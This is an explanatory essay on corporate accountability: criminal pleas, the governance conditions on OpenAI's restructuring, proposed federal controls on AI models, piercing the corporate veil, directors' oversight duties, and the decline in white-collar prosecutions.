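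In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering. Prosecutors charged it under the general conspiracy statute, and a conviction under that statute does not require a hearing. TD paid about $3 billion in penalties, and the Comptroller capped its American retail banks at their existing size. The cap will probably cost TD more than many fines would, and depositors did not have to move their money. The hearing rule may have had the opposite of its intended effect, since it gives prosecutors who do not want to risk closing a large bank a reason to choose a lesser charge.

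### OpenAI's restructuring

Officials in Delaware and California obtained conditions from the AI developer OpenAI in 2025 without accusing it of a crime. They could do so because OpenAI was founded as a charity. It incorporated in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, benefits all of humanity. It later raised billions of dollars through a for-profit subsidiary it controlled, and in 2024 it proposed to give up that control.

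Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California did not charter OpenAI, but its charity law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. Either attorney general could have sued to stop the restructuring. Even a delay past the end of 2025 would have let the Japanese investor SoftBank cut its planned investment by billions of dollars.

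After the two offices objected, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair and at least one other nonprofit director must stay off the company's board, though the chair can attend its meetings.

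These conditions come closer to correcting organizational misalignment than a fine does, because they change what directors may take into account. A fine makes harm more expensive but leaves profit as the goal. But someone still has to decide which questions concern safety. A director who wanted to release a profitable model early could describe the release date as a commercial matter, although the safety committee could still intervene.

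California set its conditions in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General (2025) memorandum of understanding, which neither side can end alone. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the state 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only once the notice contains all the important facts. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a proposed change.

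The agreement gives California time to object but no veto, and it sets no penalty for a breach. If OpenAI broke a promise, California's attorney general would have to sue in San Francisco Superior Court and persuade a judge to order compliance. Delaware's attorney general could sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The rule on safety decisions is also in the company's charter, so directors who ignored it would violate the charter as well as a promise to the state.

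The nonprofit's power over the company depends on a special class of shares, which the agreement lets the nonprofit's board give up. Most of that board may also sit on the company's board, so many directors can supervise their own decisions. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. The conditions could still matter in a crisis, when a director who wanted to stop a release would have clear legal authority to do so. But the two states obtained these conditions only because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed to restructure. The states would have no similar leverage over an AI developer that had always been an ordinary company.

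### Federal power over AI developers

Bills before Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous AI model without closing its developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as of December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must for a new drug. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the act became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. A fourth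 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). None of the bills is law. Blocking one model would be less likely to destroy a company than the loss of an audit practice was in Andersen's case, because the company could usually keep selling its other models.

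The Pentagon has already used its power as a customer against an AI developer. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. The exclusion also covers contractors' work for the department. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions had left the department unsure whether it would work when needed, and that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.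 In August a federal judge in California had ruled against a parallel designation. That judge found no credible threat and concluded that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its use of AI, whereas the bills in Congress would impose more on developers, so economic pressure from the government will not necessarily make AI companies more cautious.

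## Making owners pay: piercing the corporate veil

Fines, lost licenses and revoked charters fall on the company, while limited liability protects its owners' other wealth. A court can sometimes set that protection aside and make the owners pay the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts pierce the veil in a third to a half of the cases where they rule on the question, mostly against the owners of small companies.

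### Why limited liability weakens deterrence

Suppose a company can gain an amount G from a harmful act. It will have to pay damages D with probability p, and it owns assets worth W. Nobody can collect more than W from it, so it expects to lose p times whichever of D and W is smaller. The threat of damages deters the act only if

p × min(D, W) > G.

For example, a waste hauler can save $2 million by dumping solvents in a river. The victims have a 50% chance of tracing the solvents and winning damages of $20 million. If the hauler had $20 million, dumping would cost it $10 million on average, and it would do better to treat the waste. But it owns only $3 million in trucks and cash, so it expects to lose $1.5 million, which is less than it saves by dumping. Raising the damages to $200 million would not deter it, because it still could not lose more than $3 million.

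Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. It also discourages insurance, since an owner who can lose only $3 million has little reason to pay for $20 million of cover. Advocate Magazine's *Piercing the corporate veil to collect damages* gives the example of a medical laboratory's driver who runs a red light while texting and injures a stranger. The laboratory is an LLC with debts, no profits and the minimum insurance the state allows. Its members own real estate and investments, but the victim cannot collect from those assets unless a court pierces the veil.

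Now suppose the waste hauler has a single owner with $30 million of personal wealth. If a court were certain to pierce the veil, the expected loss would return to $10 million and dumping would no longer be profitable. If the court would pierce with probability q, the expected loss in millions is 0.5 × (3 + 17q), which exceeds $2 million once q passes 1/17, or about 6%. Even an unlikely remedy could deter the owner. But an owner who keeps the risk of piercing below 6% can still profit from dumping, unless the law also punishes the people who ordered it.

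### What a plaintiff must show

State corporation statutes mostly don't cover veil piercing, as Thompson (1991) observed in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, so judges have developed the rules case by case. The wording varies, but a plaintiff usually has to prove that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real independence, and that treating the company as separate from its owner would lead to fraud or injustice. A federal court in 1905 described the second requirement as using the company to "defeat public convenience, justify wrong, protect fraud, or defend crime".

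Domination alone is not enough to pierce the veil, because anyone who owns all of a company's shares controls it. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015), a study of American decisions, notes that most courts will not pierce the veil just because a company has a single owner.

In December 2025 an Arizona appeals court listed the usual evidence, which FlawFinder's *FlawCheck Citator* reproduces. It includes mixing company and personal money, diverting company property to personal use, stripping out assets, and undercapitalization, which means giving the company too little money for the business it runs. Paying a home mortgage from the company's account would count against the waste hauler's owner, as would moving the company's trucks to a new company once the victims sued. Courts also look for missing formalities, such as board meetings that never took place. That evidence is weaker against an LLC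 because the law requires fewer formalities of LLCs.

An Illinois case about an office lease, described in Mondaq's *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, shows how a plaintiff can satisfy both parts of the test. In 2018 Industrious, a company that rents out shared offices, sought space in a Chicago building and gave the landlord documents and articles about its financial strength, but a subsidiary signed the lease. The subsidiary defaulted in 2020, soon after the pandemic began, and the appeals court agreed that the landlord could pierce the veil. The landlord had relied on the parent's wealth, but its lease was with a subsidiary that could not meet its obligations.

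Texas makes piercing much harder. In 1989 its legislature reacted to a court decision that had allowed piercing on very broad grounds. A creditor with a contract must now prove that the owner committed actual fraud, primarily for direct personal benefit. Under the current statute, undercapitalization and missing formalities do not help such a creditor, according to SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing*. This rule is easier to defend for lenders and landlords, who can ask for a personal guarantee before they sign, than it would be for someone injured in a road accident.

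### How often courts pierce

Thompson searched a legal database for every American veil-piercing decision through 1985 and found 1,583 that settled the claim. Courts pierced the veil in 636 of them, or 40%. The rate barely changed from the 1960s to the 1980s and was similar in state and federal courts.

Three studies in the *Wake Forest Law Review* later applied the same method to samples of newer cases. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, the third, added 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014 and pooled all three samples. Courts pierced the veil in 215 of the 662 pooled cases, or 32.5%. The researchers found no sign that the 2008 financial crisis had made judges harsher or more lenient toward owners.

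*Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) covers the largest collection of cases, 2,908 from 1658 to 2006. *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (Dignam and Oh, 2019) reports that courts pierced the veil in 48.5% of them. It also examines 213 British cases from 1885 to 2014, and finds that courts disregarded the company's separateness in 36%. An earlier study of 290 English cases by Charles Mitchell had put the rate at 47%. Part of this gap may come from how the cases were counted, because Mitchell included the decision of every court that heard a case, while Dignam and Oh included only the last.

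The two American series below use nearly the same method, so they are easier to compare. Each cell shows the share of cases in which the court pierced the veil.

| | Thompson, to 1985 | *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, 1986–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 40.2% of 1,583 | 32.5% of 662 |
| One individual shareholder | 49.6% of 276 | 38.7% of 199 |
| Two or three shareholders | 46.2% of 238 | 48.6% of 138 |
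| More than three, not public | 35.0% of 263 | 21.2% of 179 |
| Public shareholders | 0 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| Parent company | 36.8% of 386 | 20.4% of 142 |
| Contract claims | 42.0% of 779 | 31.2% of 308 |
| Tort claims | 31.0% of 226 | 21.0% of 100 |
| Government as plaintiff | 57.8% of 218 | 52.7% of 55 |

Governments won more than half the time in both periods, and Dignam and Oh found British judges more willing to pierce the veil for government agencies than for companies or individuals. A state therefore seems more likely than a private victim to reach a company's owners. This may be because agencies choose stronger cases, or because judges do not want owners to evade the purpose of the statutes agencies sue under.

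The lower rate for torts weakens the case for piercing as a solution to the judgment-proof problem. Tort victims, unlike lenders, never agreed to limited liability, so one would expect courts to protect them more. Oh separated fraud claims from the rest and found that courts pierced modestly more often for torts than for contracts. Plaintiffs can present a fraud as either a tort or a breach of contract, and fraud claims succeed most often, so the way a researcher classifies them can reverse the result. British courts also pierced more often for torts than for contracts. About two-thirds of Thompson's tort cases were against corporate shareholders, and courts pierce less often to reach them than to reach individuals, which probably explains some of the gap in his figures. The evidence is inconclusive on whether tort or contract plaintiffs do better, but none of these studies found the large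 advantage for tort victims that would be needed for deterrence.

### Why an owner's risk is not 40%

The piercing rate among decided cases is much higher than the chance that a given owner will have to pay. Most companies pay their debts, and most creditors of a failed company never sue its owners. Suppose that 100,000 companies fail in a year and creditors try to pierce the veil of 500. If 450 of those suits settle or end without a written opinion, and judges pierce in 20 of the other 50, a researcher who reads the opinions will find a rate of 40%, even though judges pierced the veil of only one failed company in 5,000. Nobody knows the real figures.

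The decided cases are also unrepresentative. Owners who have plainly looted a company often settle, and creditors with no evidence often give up, so judges mostly see disputes that either side might win. The rate could therefore stay near 40% whether the rule was strict or lenient. Thompson acknowledged this problem but thought the law was uncertain enough for comparisons between types of case to remain useful. Because of the same problem, the later fall from 40% to 32.5% does not prove that judges became stricter.

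*Disputing Limited Liability* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2010) started with complaints instead of judicial opinions, using court records to follow each motion and ruling in 690 federal lawsuits filed from 2000 to 2005. Two-thirds of the cases settled. Plaintiffs won about 85% of the motions that concerned piercing, excluding defaults and pending motions, but most of these wins only allowed the claim to proceed. By the study's broadest measure, plaintiffs got some value from the piercing claim in nearly 78% of cases. That measure counts every settlement reached before a judge had dismissed the claim, including those in which the defendant may have paid for some other reason.

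Owners may pay more often than judgments show, because the threat of piercing can lead to settlements that studies of judicial opinions would miss. A settlement paid with an owner's own money deters as much as a judgment of the same size. Court records rarely show how much anyone paid, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Why small companies dominate

Of the companies whose size Boyd and Hoffman could establish, 55% had ten employees or fewer and another 26% had between 11 and 50. They estimate that a plaintiff has about a 20% chance of success against a very small company, counting some settlements as successes, and almost no chance against a company with several thousand employees. The sample contained few large companies, so the estimate for them is rough. The researchers conclude that owners can do very little to protect themselves, apart from having a very large company.

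One reason is that most companies are small, and a large one can usually pay its own debts or has insurance, so its creditors have no need to pursue the shareholders. Another is that the sole owner of a small firm is more likely to pay household bills from the company's account. But the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of company and the grounds plaintiffs alleged. They suspect that judges apply rough justice and do not see why a tiny firm should shield its owner. If so, limited liability would be least reliable for the new entrepreneurs it is supposed to encourage.

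### Shareholders of public companies

None of the studies found a court that had pierced the veil of a public company to reach its ordinary shareholders. Thompson found nine attempts and *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* found 13, and all of them failed. Neither Mitchell nor Dignam and Oh found a successful claim in Britain against a company with dispersed shareholders. The 22 American failures are too few to prove that courts never pierce in such cases, because even if they did so one time in ten, there would be about a 10% chance of 22 failures in a row. The small number of attempts is perhaps better evidence, since it suggests lawyers consider these claims hopeless.

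The veil-piercing test nearly rules out small shareholders, because someone who owns a few hundred shares does not dominate the company. Thompson also argues that if shareholders owed a company's debts, each one's risk would depend on how much the others could pay, and people could not safely buy small stakes in many companies on the stock market.

*Anderson v. Abbott* (1944) is a possible exception. Federal law then required shareholders of a failed national bank to pay toward its debts, on top of losing their investment. The shareholders in this case, apparently several thousand people, owned a holding company that owned the bank. The U.S. Supreme Court made them pay anyway, because otherwise investors could have avoided the law by owning banks through a holding company. Thompson treats the case as special because a statute had created the liability, and banking law no longer contains that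 rule. But the case shows that a legislature can make thousands of public shareholders liable for a company's debts.

Hansmann and Kraakman, who doubted that limited liability should apply to torts at all, proposed in 1990 that each shareholder owe a share of the unpaid damages in proportion to their holding. If a company left $100 million unpaid, someone with 1% of the shares would owe $1 million, so they wouldn't need to worry about whether the other shareholders could pay. Collecting small sums from thousands of people would still be expensive, and some would live in countries whose courts might not help.

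### Parents and subsidiaries

The owner a plaintiff wants to collect from can also be a public company. A chemical group, for example, may put its most dangerous plant in a subsidiary with few assets, so that a disaster bankrupts only the subsidiary. If a court pierces the subsidiary's veil, the parent has to pay, but the parent's own shareholders lose only what their shares lose in value.

Workers from a Texas asbestos factory won damages in an American court against Cape, an English company whose subsidiaries had supplied the asbestos. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), England's Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment. It saw nothing improper in arranging a corporate group so that a subsidiary would bear liability for the group's future activities. The decision seemed to rule out most piercing claims in England, although Mitchell found that their success rate rose afterwards.

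Thompson found that American courts pierce less readily against parent companies than against individual owners, and parents have done even better since 1985. Scholars had expected the opposite, because piercing against a parent does not put anyone's personal assets at risk. John Matheson's 2009 study of parents and subsidiaries also found that courts pierced in only about a fifth of cases. Studies by Oh and by Dignam and Oh agree that individual owners are at greater risk than corporate ones, although Boyd and Hoffman found no clear difference in federal lawsuits. Corporate groups may do better because they have good lawyers, who make sure that each subsidiary keeps its own accounts and holds its own meetings, in which case piercing is least useful against the organizations that can do the most damage.

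### Whether the doctrine is arbitrary

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) contains the best-known criticism of veil piercing: "Like lightning, it is rare, severe, and unprincipled." The paper goes on to argue that economics explains both limited liability and its exceptions, though people who quote the line often leave this out.

Some evidence supports the critics. In the pooled Wake Forest cases, courts that called a company the owner's "alter ego" pierced the veil 98% of the time, probably because judges use the phrase once they have decided to pierce. The choice of judge may matter too. Boyd and Hoffman estimate that a plaintiff's chance of success rises from about 15% before the most liberal federal trial judges to about 30% before the most conservative, although the estimate is uncertain. An earlier study of federal appeals courts found the reverse,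 with Democratic appointees siding with plaintiffs more often.

Macey and Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, argue that the results make more sense than the judges' language, and that courts actually pierce for three reasons: to carry out the purpose of a statute, which would cover the bank shareholders in *Anderson*; to stop owners from obtaining credit by misrepresentation, as in the Chicago lease; and to keep a bankruptcy orderly, for example when an owner has taken assets that should have gone to creditors. They analyzed the text of 9,380 opinions by computer and report that these reasons predict the outcomes.

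However, judges write opinions to justify their decisions, so a program that learns from opinions may be learning how judges explain decisions they reached on other grounds. *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, a later discussion of the theory, maintains that nobody can yet tell when or why a court will pierce the veil.

*Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?* (Gevurtz 2025) examines the facts of more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing claims. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owner had deceived creditors or improperly taken the company's assets, two grounds for piercing that most scholars accept. This is good evidence that most owners who lose have done something wrong. But the study left out the cases that owners won, including any in which an owner looted a company and escaped liability, so it cannot show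 whether courts treat similar owners alike.

On this evidence, "unprincipled" is too strong a word, at least for the cases in which courts pierce. Some vagueness is also useful. As Thompson notes, owners and their lawyers could plan around a precise rule, and courts still need piercing to deal with owners who strip a company of its assets despite the statutory limits on dividends.

Undercapitalization seems to count for little by itself, which is a more serious weakness for deterrence. It is the only ground for piercing that directly addresses the judgment-proof problem, in which a company has too little money to pay for the harm it may do. In the pooled Wake Forest cases, courts pierced 88% of the time when they found undercapitalization, and Boyd and Hoffman found that plaintiffs who alleged it did better. Macey and Mitts nevertheless conclude that it rarely, if ever, justifies piercing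 without some other ground. These findings can all be true because a judge who has already found deception or looting may also mention the lack of money.

If Macey and Mitts are right, the waste hauler's owner can stay fairly safe from personal liability by keeping separate accounts, taking only lawful dividends and telling lenders the truth. These steps don't make the river cleaner or give the company more than $3 million to pay its victims. A legislature could deal with the problem more directly by requiring every hauler to carry $20 million of insurance. The victims could then collect from the insurer, which would have a reason to check where the solvents go.

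## Making directors and officers pay

The waste hauler's owner might be safe from the company's debts, but the person who ordered the dumping can still be liable. Managers can be liable whether or not they own any of the company. The grounds are a wrong they committed themselves, a failure to supervise the company, or, under a few statutes, an offense they had the power to prevent. Managers bear prison sentences and bans personally, but the company or its insurer usually pays damages for poor supervision.

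### Taking part in the wrong

Limited liability does not protect a person who commits a wrong while working for the company. If the hauler's operations manager tells a driver to empty a tank into the river, the victims can sue the manager as well as the company, and prosecutors can charge both. Neither the victims nor the prosecutors have to pierce the corporate veil to reach the manager, but they do have to connect a particular person to the act. That is hard in a large company where one engineer designs a part, another tests it and people in a distant office receive the complaints.

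*The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) counted 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 104 of these cases, or 34%. Most of the 414 people charged were middle managers. More than 40% got no jail time, and the others got an average of 40 months. General Motors received a deferred prosecution agreement for concealing defects that had killed more than a hundred people, and prosecutors charged none of its employees.

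Because a company's guilt depends on a crime by an employee, each settlement without charges against an individual suggests that there was at least one person whom prosecutors could not identify, did not expect to convict or chose not to charge. Garrett's figures do not show which explanation applies, and only the last would be leniency.

In 2015 Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates told prosecutors to give a company no credit for cooperation unless it named everyone involved in the misconduct. Garrett doubted this would work well, because prosecutors rely on the company's own investigation to learn who did what. A company could offer up a junior employee, or what Yates called "the vice president in charge of going to jail". Garrett's earlier article, *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, argues that bringing more cases against individuals is not an adequate substitute for prosecuting companies.

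### Failing to supervise

Directors who knew nothing of a crime at their company may still have failed the company by not finding out. The modern duty of oversight comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees, had financial arrangements with doctors who referred patients to it. According to one indictment, a Minneapolis doctor received more than $1.1 million for distributing a growth hormone that Caremark marketed. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and repayments. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, to recover that money.

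Chancellor William Allen held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about lawbreaking. But he saw a "very low probability" that Caremark's directors had breached that duty. They had revised the rules on contracts with doctors, and an outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls. Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing and the board created a compliance committee that would meet at least four times a year.

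Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in 2006. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *What Is Oversight?* (2019), a plaintiff must show that the board "utterly failed" to adopt a reporting system, or had one and failed to monitor it. The plaintiff must also prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job and were not merely careless. For years, almost every such suit failed before trial.

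In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated a stockholder's suit over an early 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, a large ice cream maker. The outbreak killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. A lower court had dismissed the suit because managers had sent the board some reports on the company's operations. According to JD Supra, the complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The company had nominally complied with federal food rules, but that did not prove that the directors were watching the risk. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses the unusual facts and warns that such claims remain among the hardest to win in corporate law.

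The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who manage a company day to day. Stockholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, had harassed employees himself and ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The signs included two rounds of coordinated complaints to a federal agency and a walkout in 30 cities. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers must watch for warning signs in their own area and report them upward. They also cannot ignore credible evidence of lawbreaking elsewhere in the company on the grounds that it is someone else's responsibility. Officers, like directors, are liable under this duty only if they act in bad faith.

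Five weeks later, the court dismissed the suit against Fairhurst without deciding whether he had breached the duty. The claim belonged to McDonald's, so its board would normally decide whether to pursue it, and the stockholders had not shown that the directors were unable to judge the matter fairly. A board that wants to protect a senior colleague can often do so by declining to sue.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* describes judges as more receptive to oversight claims in recent years. But even a successful claim does little for the public. Directors owe the duty to the company, which receives any damages, so the families of those who died from Blue Bell's ice cream would get nothing from Marchand's suit. The duty also mainly concerns compliance with the law, so a tobacco company's directors can satisfy it by receiving thorough reports,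 even though the company's lawful product kills its customers.

### Who actually pays

Three arrangements stand between a manager and a bill for damages. The table gives the usual position in Delaware.

| Protection | How it works | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Exculpation | A charter clause cancels damages for carelessness | Disloyalty and bad faith; officers in suits on the company's behalf |
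| Indemnification | The company pays the manager's legal costs, and often the damages | Managers who acted in bad faith; damages owed to the company itself; anyone whose company is insolvent |
| Insurance | An insurer pays the costs and damages up to a limit | Sums above the limit; fraud that a court has finally established |

Delaware first allowed exculpation clauses in 1986, after its Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, liable for approving its sale without properly informing themselves. The case settled for $23.5 million, of which insurance could cover $10 million. The buyer's owners paid most of the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend exculpation to senior officers, though not for suits on the company's behalf.

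An oversight claim alleges bad faith, so exculpation should not defeat it. But both sides have reasons to settle before a judge decides. The directors avoid a finding that could lose them their insurance coverage, and the plaintiffs can collect from the insurer, which may be able to pay more than the directors could. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled oversight claims about the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

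Outside directors sit on a company's board but do not manage the company. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner tried to find every case since 1980 in which outside directors of an American public company had paid damages or legal fees themselves. They searched court and press records and interviewed insurers, brokers and senior lawyers at 91 law firms. They found 13 cases in 25 years, ten of which involved failed oversight. Only the Trans Union directors had paid after a trial. Investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies from 1991 to 2004 alone, so even if all 13 payments had come from those suits, outside directors would have paid in about one in 250.

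WorldCom's twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million in 2005 after an accounting fraud bankrupted the telephone company, and Enron's paid $14.5 million in two settlements. Black and his colleagues attribute these payments to a rare combination of circumstances: each company was insolvent, the likely damages exceeded its insurance, investors could sue under a statute that did not require proof that directors intended fraud, and the directors had enough money to be worth pursuing.

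The study ends in 2005 and may have missed some confidential payments. It also excludes executives, who are more likely to have known of a fraud and sometimes do pay. But *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* reports the same pattern in other countries with quite different laws, which suggests that companies and insurers will cover directors wherever the law lets them.

Some protection is sensible. A director who earns $300,000 a year from a board seat cannot pay for a $5 billion loss, and might refuse the seat or veto any risky project if the law made directors liable for such losses. Lawsuits also take up directors' time and damage their reputations, even when insurers pay. But the same insurance covers both directors who ignored warnings and those who had bad luck, provided they settle.

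### Delaware, Texas and Nevada in 2025

*An Eras Tour of Delaware Corporate Law* (Laster, 2025) describes a system in which judges develop the law case by case. In 2025 legislatures took a larger part in making that kind of law, and three states competing for incorporations made it harder to sue the people who run companies.

Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which became law in March, narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records before they sue. Stockholders can generally obtain board minutes and the papers directors received, but usually not emails. A plaintiff could still prove from the minutes that a board never discussed food safety, as in Blue Bell's case, but it will be harder to show that managers privately warned one another about the danger. The law also made it easier for boards to protect deals with controlling stockholders from challenge.

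Texas went further in May with Senate Bill 29. Shareholders of a listed company must now show that a director or officer committed fraud, intentional misconduct, an ultra vires act or a knowing violation of law. The company can also require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $100 billion, a 3% threshold is $3 billion of stock, which would exclude nearly every individual and many pension funds. Shareholders can combine their holdings to meet the threshold, but they first have to find each other.

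Nevada law already shielded directors and officers from damages unless someone proved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, even if the company's charter had no clause limiting their liability. The state's Assembly Bill 239, also from May 2025, narrowed the duties of controlling stockholders and let companies require that a judge, not a jury, decide internal disputes. These state laws weaken private suits by shareholders but do not protect managers from federal prosecution. The loss of private suits matters more when prosecutors bring fewer cases.

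### Offenses a manager could have prevented

A few federal statutes let prosecutors convict a manager who neither took part in an offense nor knew about it. This is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. After the company shipped mislabeled and substandard drugs, a jury convicted Dotterweich but acquitted the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority reasoned that it was fairer to put the risk on people who could at least inform themselves about the drugs than on customers who could do nothing.

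*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park, who left the problem to subordinates. A second inspection found rodents still there. The Court upheld Park's conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to use it. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant any harm, but a manager who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defense.

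This rule removes the main obstacle to convicting senior managers, because prosecutors can prove most of the case from the manager's position. It also gives managers a reason to ask questions, whereas under a rule that requires knowledge they are safer if they avoid learning too much. Critics object that it can make a criminal of someone who did nothing blameworthy, and that a president with 36,000 employees cannot inspect every warehouse. Being able to delegate does not solve this problem if every subordinate's failure becomes the president's crime. The objection is weaker in Park's case because inspectors had told him by letter where to look.

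Prosecutors use the doctrine mainly in cases about food, drugs and medical devices, and sometimes pollution. A first offense under the food and drug law is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in prison, and most defendants avoid prison. Two exceptions were Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran the Iowa egg business behind a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. They received three months each, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, pleaded guilty to a food safety misdemeanor in 2023 and paid a $100,000 fine, after a jury failed to agree on more serious charges.

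Prosecutors may now use the doctrine even less often. An executive order of May 2025 discouraged federal agencies from criminally enforcing regulations against people who did not knowingly break them. The order left *Park* and the food and drug statute in place, so a later administration could return to them.

### Fewer prosecutions

Federal white-collar prosecutions had been declining long before 2025. TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025), which draws on Justice Department case records, counts 4,332 prosecutions in the 2024 fiscal year, down from 10,269 thirty years earlier. Only 44 of the 4,332 were against corporations. *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (Wiggins and Palma, 2026) reports that 2025 had the fewest white-collar prosecutions of any year since at least 1986.

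Prosecutors brought 2,008 cases in the six months to March 2026, according to The Economist's *There’s never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026). At that pace, the annual total would be about half what it was 20 years ago. By June the six-month average was 18% lower than a year earlier, according to TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026).

These totals include identity theft, tax fraud and false insurance claims, so most of the defendants probably never managed a large company. TRAC's narrower corporate fraud category contains 2,238 convictions from 1986 to 2024, or fewer than 60 a year. Managers convicted in that category received an average of 32 months in prison, a serious threat to anyone who expects to be caught.

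In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division said prosecuting individuals was its first priority. It also promised not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and correct the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. But the department also moved staff to immigration work, and TRAC cites news reports that the FBI told its agents to spend about a third of their time on it. In the administration's first six months, the department closed investigations of 23,000 defendants in cases ranging from terrorism to white-collar crime. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Enforcement Vacuum Opens a Strategy Window for Defendants* (2026) warns those defendants that a later prosecutor can reopen their files. Most federal crimes have a five-year time limit, though, so some managers will avoid charges because the time runs out.

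The Justice Department (2026) describes 2025 as "record-setting" for its Fraud Section. The national total can still fall, because the section is one specialist unit and local U.S. attorneys bring most federal cases. Mintz (2026) finds that the section's priorities have shifted toward fraud against the government, such as cheating on federal contracts or evading tariffs, and the White House announced a new fraud division in January 2026. A manager who overcharges the Pentagon may therefore be more likely to be prosecuted than one who misleads customers.

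### Banning people from management

Britain routinely uses a penalty that insurance cannot cover. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court can ban an unfit director from running any company, usually for two to 15 years. Many directors accept a ban without a trial. Breaking a ban is a crime and can make the person liable for the new company's debts.

*What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us* (Mather, 2026) reports 1,158 director disqualifications in the year to March 2026, compared with 1,037 the year before and 1,222 the year before that. The average ban lasted 8.1 years. The 1,158 disqualifications were about 22 times the number of companies that British courts wound up in the public interest that year, so officials remove directors far more readily than they close live companies.

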